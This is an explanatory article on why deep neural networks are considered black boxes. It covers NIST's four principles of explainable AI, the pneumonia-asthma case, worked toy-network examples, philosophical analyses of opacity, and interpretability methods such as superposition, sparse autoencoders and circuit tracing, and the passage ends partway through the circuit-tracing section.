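# Why deep learning models are called black boxes, and what NIST's four principles of explainable AI try to address

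## What does it mean to call a deep learning model a black box?

Deep learning is a method of building software in which a developer fits a large mathematical model to examples instead of writing rules. The model is a deep neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between those units come from the examples. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without understanding how it turns one into the other. A deep network is a slightly unusual black box because its developers can see every number inside it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular output.

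AI systems contribute to medical diagnoses, loan decisions and recommendations about jail sentences, and the people affected may reasonably ask for reasons. In September 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) for systems that should give reasons. Under its principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs or its process (Explanation), the intended audience should be able to understand those reasons (Meaningful), the reasons should correctly reflect how the system worked (Explanation Accuracy), and the system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended and with enough confidence in its output (Knowledge Limits).

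### The pneumonia study

An early example of the problem comes from the mid-1990s, when a large project across several institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. Gregory Cooper and fourteen co-authors published the comparison in 1997. Such predictions matter partly because the disease is common. According to seminar slides on the case from Brunel University (2018), more than three million Americans a year catch pneumonia outside hospital, with over a million hospital admissions. With a good estimate of risk, a doctor could admit the patients in danger and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for them because hospitals are risky for people with weak immune systems.

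Rich Caruana, one of the fourteen, returned to the case in a 2015 paper with Lou and other colleagues. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, as measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds up the results. On the other dataset the network's lead was only about 0.02. The project team still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

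Their reason came from another method in the same comparison, a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the network, but a doctor could read its rules, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This is medically backwards, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The data recorded what happened to asthmatics under aggressive treatment, but the team wanted to use the model to decide who should get treatment.

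Developers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on patients held back from training. That check could not have exposed the error, because the held-back asthmatics had received the same intensive care, so a model scored better for rating them low-risk. Caruana (2022) argues in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that whether such a model is correct depends on its use, since a health insurer could use it as it is, but a hospital would have to repair it before using it to guide treatment.

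The team inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern, but nobody found the pattern inside it. They reasoned that the network had learned from the same data and was better at picking up patterns. The inference seems sound, since the logistic regression had picked up the pattern too.

The team could fix the problem in the logistic regression by changing one weight. They also knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. But they decided against using the network because they worried it had learned other patterns that no readable rule had happened to reveal. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive care, the network might recommend sending them home.

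Later work supports this worry. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to one of the original datasets, which had 14,199 patients, 46 variables for each and 1,542 deaths. They found the asthma pattern again, along with two that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. Caruana later told the American Association for the Advancement of Science, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the old network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too, without anyone knowing.

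Joel Dudley's group at Mount Sinai hospital in New York built Deep Patient, a network that predicts diagnoses from the health records of 700,000 people. In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, Dudley says that opacity worries him less as long as clinical trials can show a model is safe, and he points out that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. That is a fair point about drugs, but the pneumonia team was deciding whether to begin a trial, and the network could have sent asthmatics home during one.

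### How a network computes an answer

A neural network consists of units, also called neurons or nodes. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple activation function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, each later layer works on the outputs of the one before, and the last layer gives the answer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

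Here is a network small enough to read. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row the total inside h2 is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. In the last row h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

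Each part of the network is easy to describe. The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on. The unit h2 stays at zero unless both inputs are on, in which case the output uses it to cancel the count. Anyone who understands this can explain any output of the network and predict the effect of changing a weight.

Stacking layers adds something only because an activation function like ReLU sits between them. Without ReLU, the three lines collapse into a single sum, y = 2 − x1 − x2, which gives 2 when both inputs are off. No other weights would make a plain sum work. It needs a bias of 0 to output 0 for two zeros, and both weights must be 1 to output 1 for each single input, but then it outputs 2 for two ones instead of 0.

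### How a network learns, and what changes with size

A person can set nine parameters by hand, as in the example, but in deep learning a training procedure sets them. The procedure starts with random weights. It runs a training example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats these steps with another training example.

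Suppose every parameter of the small network is right except the weight on h2 in the last line, which is −1 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), the network gives 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. The error, measured as the square of the difference, is 1. The slope of the error with respect to this weight is 2 × (output − right answer) × h2, which is 2. A positive slope means that a larger weight would increase the error, so the procedure lowers the weight by the slope times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from −1 to −1.2, the output falls to 0.8 and the error falls to 0.64. If the other weights stay fixed, ten such steps bring the weight to about −1.89, and twenty bring it to about −1.99.

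Real training moves all the weights at once. Backpropagation finds the slopes by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared the result to a box with millions of knobs, Scientific American reported. By the time of that report, the largest models already had nearly a trillion parameters. Training sets each knob wherever it helps lower the error. The procedure doesn't require a unit to stand for something a person could name, the way h1 stands for a count.

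In a model with billions of parameters, each unit still multiplies, adds and applies a simple function, and a person could in principle check any step. But reading a billion parameters at one per second would take nearly 32 years, and the reader would have only a list of numbers, without a short description such as "h1 counts the inputs and h2 cancels the count". Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that an honest explanation would trace the firing of every node, and that the resulting trail would be "completely uninterpretable to a human". Size may not be the only cause, but it is enough to prevent the kind of reading that worked above.

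### Where the phrase comes from

In the 1920s, before engineers had the term "black box", circuit theorists were already describing some components only by the relation between the voltages and currents at their terminals. The term seems to date from the Second World War, when engineers at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. An engineer who knew what one of these devices did to a signal could use it without opening the case.

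After the war the idea passed to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Elizabeth Petrick's history, *Building the Black Box* (2020), traces it through the cyberneticians' publications and personal writings. One of them, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, imagined a sealed device from an alien source. An experimenter can learn about it only by flipping its switches and noting what happens, but after enough trials can predict what it will do next.

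The small network can also show a limit of this method. A second network for the same task computes g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and y = g1 + g2. It gives the same output as the first on all four inputs, but it compares the inputs instead of counting them. An experimenter who could try only zeros and ones could not tell which network was in the box. The difference appears only on unfamiliar inputs. For example, if both x1 and x2 are 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The pneumonia team faced a similar difficulty, since they could infer little from good predictions for past patients about patients who would receive different care.

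Ashby also held that all real objects are black boxes, because nobody knows any object completely. Even a bicycle depends on forces between atoms that its rider cannot inspect. His textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, suggests a way to narrow the label, which might otherwise be too broad to be useful. It notes that a pendulum has a temperature, a crystalline structure and a surface film of moisture as well as a length and a position, and says that investigators should study only the facts relevant to an interest they already have. By that standard, someone who wants to mend a bicycle can see enough of how it works, but the pneumonia network was too opaque for someone who wanted to know which patients it would put in danger.

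In machine learning, the phrase has a somewhat different meaning. Ashby's experimenter doesn't know how the device works because it is sealed, whereas the developer of a deep network can look inside and still not understand how it works. Some researchers still study networks from the outside, as Ashby's experimenter did. David Gunning, who ran a US defence research programme on explainable AI, described to Scientific American an "observer approach" in which a programmer might feed a network pieces of a cat picture one at a time to see which of them lead it to answer "cat". Other researchers, including Fern, try to understand the activity inside the network.

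### Three reasons a model can be opaque

People also use "black box" for models that are opaque for different reasons. Jenna Burrell distinguished three of these reasons in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016).

One reason to call a model a black box is that its owner keeps it secret. A company may refuse to publish its model to protect a trade secret, or because it fears that people would game the system. Even a very simple model, such as a points table for loan applicants, would then be hidden from the applicants. Publishing the model would solve this problem, but Phillips and colleagues warn that even explanations could expose intellectual property if a user collects enough of them.

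Another reason a model can be a black box is that most people lack the training to read program code or a table of regression weights, so a published model may be as hard for them to understand as a secret one. The remedy is education, or an expert who can explain the model.

Burrell's remaining kind of opacity arises from the way machine learning works at scale, and it affects even experts with full access. The pneumonia team had the network, the data and the expertise to understand both, but they still could not list what the network had learned. Similarly, developers can release a deep network for anyone to download and may still understand it no better than before. People arguing about "opening the black box" often misunderstand each other because one side is asking for disclosure and the other is talking about a model that nobody can follow.

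### Explainable and interpretable

The vocabulary is not settled. Phillips and colleagues switch from "black-box" to "closed-box" partway through their report, with no change of meaning. "Explainability" and "interpretability" cause more trouble, because authors use them differently and some treat them as the same thing.

In their NIST report, Phillips and colleagues survey earlier work that uses "interpretable" in different ways. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, applies the word to models, and advises against black-box models in high-stakes decisions unless no interpretable model can match their accuracy. Leilani Gilpin and colleagues apply "interpretability" to explanations, and describe a trade-off between how interpretable an explanation is and how complete it is. Zachary Lipton uses the term for both transparent models and explanations produced after the fact. David Broniatowski,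 who co-wrote the report, argues on psychological grounds that interpretability and explainability are separate requirements.

The logistic regression in the pneumonia study was interpretable in Rudin's sense because a doctor could look at the weight on asthma and see that it was wrong. NIST calls a system explainable if it supplies evidence, support or reasoning related to its outputs or its process. A deep network can meet this definition if a separate tool supplies reasons for its outputs, even though the network itself remains just as hard to read.

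## Which properties of a deep network make it hard to understand?

Size is the most obvious explanation, since anyone can read the nine-parameter network and nobody can read one with billions. Large networks also differ from the small one in other ways, and writers have proposed several of these as causes. The philosopher Anders Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), tries to work out which properties are enough to make a network opaque. The answer matters because a remedy aimed at the wrong property won't help. For example, some engineers build networks whose parameters can take only two values, but these will be no easier to understand if continuous values are not what makes networks opaque.

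### Two kinds of opacity

In Søgaard's terms, a network has inference-opacity if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opacity if they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced its parameters.

He compares these to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the x-ray that looks like a tumour, which explains the diagnosis from the input, or say that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer, which explains it from experience. Researchers can estimate which training examples most influenced an output, but he considers the methods generally unreliable. Two networks that start from different random weights will respond to different examples, even if they see the same data in the same order, because what a network learns from an example depends on the errors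 it is making at the time.

Both definitions concern the algorithm, but a person might also want to know about its code or a particular run. In 2020, Kathleen Creel distinguished three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing how the algorithm works as a whole, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. A programmer could know every line of a deep network's code and keep a full log of one run, but still lack functional transparency.

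An older definition, from Paul Humphreys in 2009, makes opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know all the elements of it that are relevant to what they want to know. On this view, a network could become less opaque as researchers learn more about it. Søgaard's definitions are stricter because they depend on what an expert can say on inspection. A network could be inference-opaque in his sense even if a research team could work out its reasons through months of experiments.

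### The five suspects and the test

The table lists the five properties with Søgaard's verdicts.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It computes with values on a continuous scale, such as 0.37 | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | It does more than add up weighted inputs | No | No |
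| Instrumentality | Its parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training adjusts it on one small batch of examples after another | No | Yes, unless every order of the examples leads to the same model |

To test whether a property makes a model hard to understand, Søgaard starts with a model that people can already read, adds the property, and asks whether they can still read it. If they can't, the property is sufficient for opacity. As a reviewer of his paper pointed out, this is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in everything except the suspected cause. Removing a property from a deep network might not reveal its effect, because opacity may have more than one cause. Similarly, if a book is hard because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

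He uses two readable models. One is a decision tree, a set of nested if-then questions that a program derives from data. His example labels red cylinders and blue boxes 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders 0. The small network solved the same problem with "red" and "box" as its two inputs, since the label is 1 when exactly one of them is true.

A Naive Bayes model records how common each feature is in each class and multiplies these frequencies to find the most probable class for a new item. In the paper's example, half of the objects belong to class 1. That class is 90% boxes and 10% cylinders, while class 0 is half boxes and half cylinders. (The paper prints 0.1 for the cylinders in class 0, but this must be a slip, as the two shares must add up to 1.) For a box, the model compares 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and predicts class 1. For a cylinder, it compares 0.05 with 0.25 and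 predicts class 0. Anyone can redo these calculations and get the frequencies by counting the training examples, so the model has neither kind of opacity.

### Size

Søgaard argues that size alone can make a model hard to understand, even when each parameter is easy to read. He expects many machine-learning researchers to say that the Naive Bayes model would still be readable with a million parameters, because a reader can interpret each frequency separately. But in a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, four positive words might outweigh two negative ones in a 50-word review, and eight might outweigh four in a 100-word review. As the reviews get longer, the reader soon has to weigh more words than anyone can hold in mind. For some problems a few words are enough to decide the answer, but often no such short solution exists. A decision tree with thousands of nested questions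 would be too hard to follow for the same reason.

Søgaard seems right that nobody could take in all of such a decision at once. But a large Naive Bayes model is easier to examine than a deep network. Each word changes the comparison by a fixed factor, whatever the other words are, so a reader can rank the words by their effect, look at the top twenty and know exactly how much they have left out. In a deep network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others. Søgaard accepts that this adds to the complexity, but he claims only that size alone is enough to make a model hard to understand.

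Reading a deep network's parameters one by one also fails because their positions are arbitrary. Here is the small network again with its two hidden units swapped:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = −2·h1 + h2

If units in the same hidden layer change places, each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay the same but its list of parameters changes. (Søgaard describes this as reordering parameters, though strictly the units are reordered.) A layer of three units has 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, a layer of 10 has 10! = 3,628,800, and two layers of 10 have about 13 trillion combined. The sizes of the weights are also partly arbitrary. Doubling every weight going into a ReLU unit, along with its bias, and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

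Two experts could therefore compare long lists of numbers without noticing that the lists describe the same function. This is a good reason to think networks are hard to compare, but it doesn't prove that any one of them is hard to read, because the small network is as readable after the swap as it was before.

A model's size does not make it hard to understand how training produced its parameters. Even in a Naive Bayes model with a billion parameters, each one is a frequency that a person could check by counting.

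### Continuity and nonlinearity

Continuous values don't by themselves make a model hard to understand, though some writers blame them because people may reason better with categories than with decimals. Small Naive Bayes models are readable even though they use continuous probabilities. A decision tree can split on a continuous quantity such as age, separating people older than 15 from the rest, without becoming harder to follow.

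Søgaard gives easily understood examples of nonlinearity, although it is a more popular explanation for why deep networks are hard to understand. A linear model only adds up weighted inputs. ReLU is nonlinear, but Søgaard compares it to a simple tax system with a threshold, which most people can understand. The coloured-shapes tree is also nonlinear. He adds nonlinearity to Naive Bayes with a step that is easy to follow. He takes a model that estimates the probability that a product review is positive and uses it to find opinionated reviews, which are those with either a very high or a very low probability.

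One threshold may be easy when a chain of them is not, so he gives a chain of two:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and otherwise x

g(x) = 4·f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and otherwise x

The result is x when x is 15 or less, 4x + 3 when x is between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 when x is above 30. Readers can follow three cases. A long enough chain would be too much for them, but they would blame its length, which they count as a form of size.

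In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, John Zerilli (2022) gives linearity a larger role. He calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which requires it to be linear and have few inputs. A linear model with many inputs is not fathomable, but it is still intelligible because a person can inspect it piece by piece. He thinks a deep network is neither fathomable nor intelligible, only tractable, meaning that a computer can carry out its calculations.

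Søgaard answers with a rule applied to the output of his Naive Bayes model. The rule outputs "confident" if the probability of class 1 is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. For a box the probability is 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64, so the output is "not confident". For a cylinder it is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17, so the output is "confident". The rule is nonlinear, so on Zerilli's account it should be neither fathomable nor intelligible, but it is obviously both. Zerilli himself lists boosted decision trees and random forests as intelligible, although both combine many decision trees and neither is linear.

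### Parameters without a defined meaning

Each question in a decision tree is about something in the world, such as colour, but nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit in a deep network should stand for. Some philosophers think this is why deep networks are opaque.

Søgaard points out that scientists routinely use intermediate quantities. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density. A decision tree that asked about mass would be no harder to read than one that asked about volume and density. Clustering programs, which sort data into groups that nobody defined beforehand, also count as transparent by the usual standards. He accepts that a quantity can be hard to grasp if it combines many inputs in a complicated way, but again he attributes this to size.

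Mass is an easy example because people already have the concept. A fairer test would add a quantity without a name, such as three times a patient's age minus twice their pulse. A doctor could calculate it and see which way each input pushes the result, which is enough to avoid inference-opacity. But the doctor might not know why this quantity should predict anything.

### The order of training

Few writers had blamed incrementality before Søgaard did. A model with a single weight, w, shows why it matters. Suppose the model always outputs w, which starts at 0, and the right answer is 1 for training example A and 0 for training example B. Training works as it did for the small network, with a step size of 0.1. If A comes first, w rises to 0.2 and then falls to 0.16. If B comes first, w stays at 0 and then rises to 0.2. The same two examples produce different models depending on their order.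 A program that averaged the right answers would get 0.5 in either order.

With two training examples, a person could try both orders and see which one gives the final weight. In real training, thousands or millions of examples may affect each parameter, some of them several times, and developers often don't record the order. Søgaard therefore holds that even a deep network with two parameters would be training-opaque.

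Some programs build a decision tree by taking in one example at a time. The order of the examples can affect the tree that ID4 or ID5 builds, but ID5R builds the same tree whatever the order. Deep learning has no such guarantee, because training can produce many different sets of weights.

Incrementality, the fact that a network learns its weights gradually, has no effect on inference-opacity, the difficulty of understanding how the network gets from input to output. A network's random starting weights could, by a tiny chance, exactly match those another network reached after long training. The two networks would then be equally hard to understand, although one of them had never seen any data.

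Developers could reduce training-opacity by recording the starting weights and every batch, but the record would be too long for anyone to read. For a network with n parameters trained on m batches, Søgaard estimates that an account of the training would have to summarise at least m × n² interactions, or 10¹⁸ if n and m are both a million. Even a list of the changes to each parameter would have m × n entries, or a trillion. He suggests predicting the finished model from a few dozen facts about the dataset instead, though this would leave out what happened during training. Size therefore seems to contribute to training-opacity in deep networks, even if it doesn't in Naive Bayes.

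### Do the properties work together?

A test that adds one property at a time can't show what several do together, and Zerilli thinks the combination is what matters. In his view, a large linear model is obscure only because people have limited attention and working memory. A deep network is also nonlinear and learns its parameters with little human direction. He argues that this creates a different kind of opacity, because it is practically impossible to disentangle how the network's inputs affect each other.

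Søgaard has two replies. First, many deep networks lack some of the five properties, since some have no nonlinear activation functions and others have parameters that take only two values. All the relevant networks are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are some models that people usually consider transparent, such as online random forests, which build many decision trees from a stream of examples. Second, he has found no small model that is inference-opaque. He proposes, as a "bold empirical hypothesis", that there are none, and admits he has not proved that size is the only cause.

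His random forest example seems to undermine his argument. If a large online random forest is transparent, then size alone doesn't make a model opaque. If it is opaque, it can't show that the other properties are harmless in a large model. Small forests are transparent, as he says, but this shows only that instrumentality and incrementality don't make a small model opaque.

The lack of small opaque models is better evidence. It suggests that a model has to be large to be opaque, but the other properties could still affect how much size adds to the difficulty of understanding a model. Nonlinearity clearly does. Layers without activation functions collapse into a single weighted sum, so a network of such layers with two inputs, one output and a million parameters would reduce to two weights and a constant. A computer could do the multiplication, and an expert could read the result in seconds.

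This shortcut fails with activation functions because they let the effect of one input depend on another. In the coloured-shapes problem, being red changes the label of a cylinder from 0 to 1 and the label of a box from 1 to 0, so nobody can describe the effect of red without mentioning the shape. Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations to check, but twenty have 1,048,576. A particular network may follow a simpler pattern, but someone would have to find it.

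The number of parameters is only a rough measure of the difficulty. Søgaard says in a footnote that some designs need a million parameters to express what others express in a thousand. He mentions problems for which a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of 2^(N−1) + 1 parameters, while a network with 2·log₂(N) layers needs a number that grows in proportion to N. If N is 16, the single-layer formula gives 32,769, while the deeper network has eight layers and far fewer parameters. His conclusion would be safer if "size" meant the length of the shortest description of what a network does, but no general method exists for finding that description.

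### What has the network learned?

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished how a deep network changes in response to data from what it learns about the data. He argued that the difficulty of knowing what the network has learned sets deep learning apart from other scientific models.

Baldi and colleagues (2014) used simulated particle physics data to compare methods for distinguishing collisions of interest from ordinary ones. Physicists usually help such programs by calculating quantities from the detector's measurements, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it could reach the detector. The older methods did much worse without these quantities, but the deep network did almost as well as it did with them, so it had apparently found equivalent information for itself.

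In 2018 Chang and colleagues identified what a network was using without examining its weights. They adjusted simulated data so that a chosen physical quantity no longer carried any information, and measured how much the network's performance fell. In one case, the network could no longer tell signal from background after they removed the mass of a new particle. In another, it could still partly distinguish them until the team also removed a quantity related to the angles of the outgoing particles. Boge takes this as evidence that people can investigate what a network learned separately from how it learned. But Chang's team already knew which quantities to try. In a search for an unknown particle, a network might pick up a real pattern that no physicist knew how to describe.

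Søgaard doubts that this opacity is unique to deep networks. Experts commonly find other kinds of model inference-opaque too, so if Boge means something that only deep networks have, it must be subtly different from inference-opacity. The pneumonia study helps show what the difference might be. Doctors could read the rule about asthma, but they had to know about intensive care to understand why it held. The neural network's size can explain why nobody found that pattern in it, but not why the readable rule was misleading. Boge is therefore right that there is a further problem, but readable models can have it too.

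Later work has mostly taken up this further problem. In *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), Claus Beisbart asks when scientists can understand why something happened because a network predicted it. He argues that the network must contain a broadly correct explanation, and that the scientists must accept it with good reason and be able to draw inferences from it. Typically they don't know whether the network contains an explanation at all. Deep networks can forecast the weather about as well as the best conventional models, with almost no meteorology built in, but a storm forecast doesn't explain why the storm is coming. Beisbart allows that scientists can use networks to find information that helps with explanation. Kieval's position in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026) is close to Boge's. He argues that scientists who apply general-purpose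 networks with little theory skip the interpretive work that normally makes a model represent something.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the talk of black boxes altogether. They argue that people know the mechanism of these systems because people designed and built them. That is true of the layers, activation functions and training procedure, and is roughly what Zerilli means by calling a network tractable. But nobody designed the individual weights, and inference-opacity concerns what those weights do together. Søgaard himself says that deep networks are in a sense not opaque at all, because a computer could print out every step, even if nobody could follow them all.

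### The cost of a shorter account

If a network is hard to understand because of its size, people need a smaller account of it, which will usually leave something out. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where the shorter the summary, the more it has to drop. Some methods can remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. A saliency map, which scores each part of the input by its effect on the output, is short enough to read, but Søgaard cites research that found existing maps unreliable.

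He expresses the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

(total difference between the summary's outputs and the network's outputs) + λ × (number of non-zero parameters in the summary)

The number λ sets the weight given to brevity. The small network has seven non-zero parameters, and the table shows the penalty for each of three possible summaries of it on the four inputs made of zeros and ones.

| Summary | Wrong outputs | Non-zero parameters | Cost |
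|---|---|---|---|
| The network that compares the inputs, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) | 0 | 6 | 6λ |
| Output 1 if x1 + x2 is above 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2λ |
| Always output 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The comparing network minimizes the objective when λ is below 0.25. The rule with one error does so when λ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and always outputting 0 does so when λ is above 0.5.

A copy of the original network would have a penalty of 7λ, so the comparing network always scores better. The comparing network gets a perfect score for faithfulness because it matches all four outputs. But it works differently from the original, and their outputs differ when both inputs are 0.5. A short summary can match every output that anyone has checked and still be wrong about how the network works.

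## How much of a network's inner working can researchers now read?

Researchers may learn more about an inference-opaque network with better tools than by inspection alone. Those who work in mechanistic interpretability build such tools to try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent and how the network computes with them. Most of their recent work concerns language models, which are deep networks trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can now identify many of the concepts a language model represents while it works, and sometimes follow a chain of them to the output. They can't do this for most prompts, and they disagree about how much more the methods will reveal.

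### Why single units rarely stand for single concepts

The simplest way to read a network is to see which inputs activate each unit. This worked for the small network, where h1 counted the inputs, and it works in parts of some image networks, where certain units respond to curves. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that units this easy to interpret seem to be rare in large language models. Many units respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

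Their explanation depends on the idea of a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a dog's snout in a photograph or a mention of a particular person in a sentence. (In a data table, "feature" means an input variable such as age.) Elhage and colleagues have no definition they are fully happy with. They mostly use "feature" for a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a unit to, and they admit this is slightly circular.

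The outputs of a layer's units form a list of numbers, so the state of a layer with two units is a point in a plane. A network can represent a feature as a direction in that plane, because a unit in the next layer can detect a direction with a single weighted sum. The direction doesn't have to line up with any one unit. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but if they only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit can grow exponentially with n. Superposition means storing more features than the layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

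Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features, A, B and C, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). The network can point them 120° apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's state is the sum of the arrows for the features that are on. The first unit has a value of 1 when only A is on and −0.5 when only B or only C is on, so it responds to all three features and doesn't represent any single one.

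To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each number in the state by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the products. The sum is 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for an arrow with either of the others. ReLU then turns negative sums into zero.

| Features on | Readout of (A, B, C) before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
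| A, B and C | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The readout is perfect when one feature is on. When two are on, it shows the right features at half their strength. When all three are on, their arrows cancel, so the layer looks the same as when no features are on.

The alternative is to give A and B a unit each and always read C as off. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the features occur. If each is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, dropping C gives an average squared error of 0.05. The 120° arrangement gives only about 0.004, because two or more features are on together less than 1% of the time. If each is on half the time, dropping C gives an error of 0.5 and the 120° arrangement about 0.56, so superposition is the worse choice. Many real features are rare; most words in a text, for example, do not refer to Martin Luther King.

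Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements on their own during training. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W holds one arrow for each feature and b holds the biases. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features if all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

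The data were artificial, and the team thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), treats the half-strength values in the table as a general drawback of filtering out interference, which also shrinks the values the readout keeps. It adds that a single linear readout can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features.

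Superposition complicates Søgaard's view that networks are hard to read because of their size, since even in a layer with two units, neither unit has a meaning of its own. Someone who knew the three directions could still read that layer easily, so it is not the kind of small opaque model he says he has never found. Large networks are hard to read because nobody knows the directions in advance.

### Finding the directions

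Training networks to avoid superposition has proven difficult and may stay impractical until developers have orders of magnitude more computing power, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). Most researchers therefore search for the directions after training, often with a sparse autoencoder.

They first run the network on a large amount of text and record the state of one layer, h, at each token. They then train a second network to reproduce each recorded state after passing it through a hidden layer that is usually much wider than the original one:

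f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The list f gives the strength of each feature, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The original network doesn't change during this training, and nobody has to label the text. In the basic version, the second network learns to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the recorded state and the copy. The second term penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each state with a few of them. This is close to Søgaard's trade-off between faithfulness and brevity, except that his penalty is based on the number of parameters in a summary.

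For the two-unit layer, an ideal autoencoder with hidden units for A, B and C would turn the state (1, 0) into the strengths (1, 0, 0) and rebuild the state exactly, with a loss of λ. In a language model, researchers label each hidden unit, for example as "Texas", after reading the passages that activate it most. Training produces the directions, but the labels are researchers' interpretations and may be wrong.

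### Following features to the output

A list of active features doesn't explain how they lead to an answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a method for tracing this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an attribution graph.

Their models have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token. The team trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs instead of copying a layer's state, again with a penalty for using many features. A feature can read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of all the later ones. The researchers then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder to get a "replacement model" built from features.

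To study one prompt, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model and add an error term to correct any error in the transcoder's output. One feature's direct effect on another is then the first feature's strength times a connection weight. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a connection weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the next feature's input. The graph shows each feature as a point and each contribution as an arrow, with paths running from the words of the prompt to the output.

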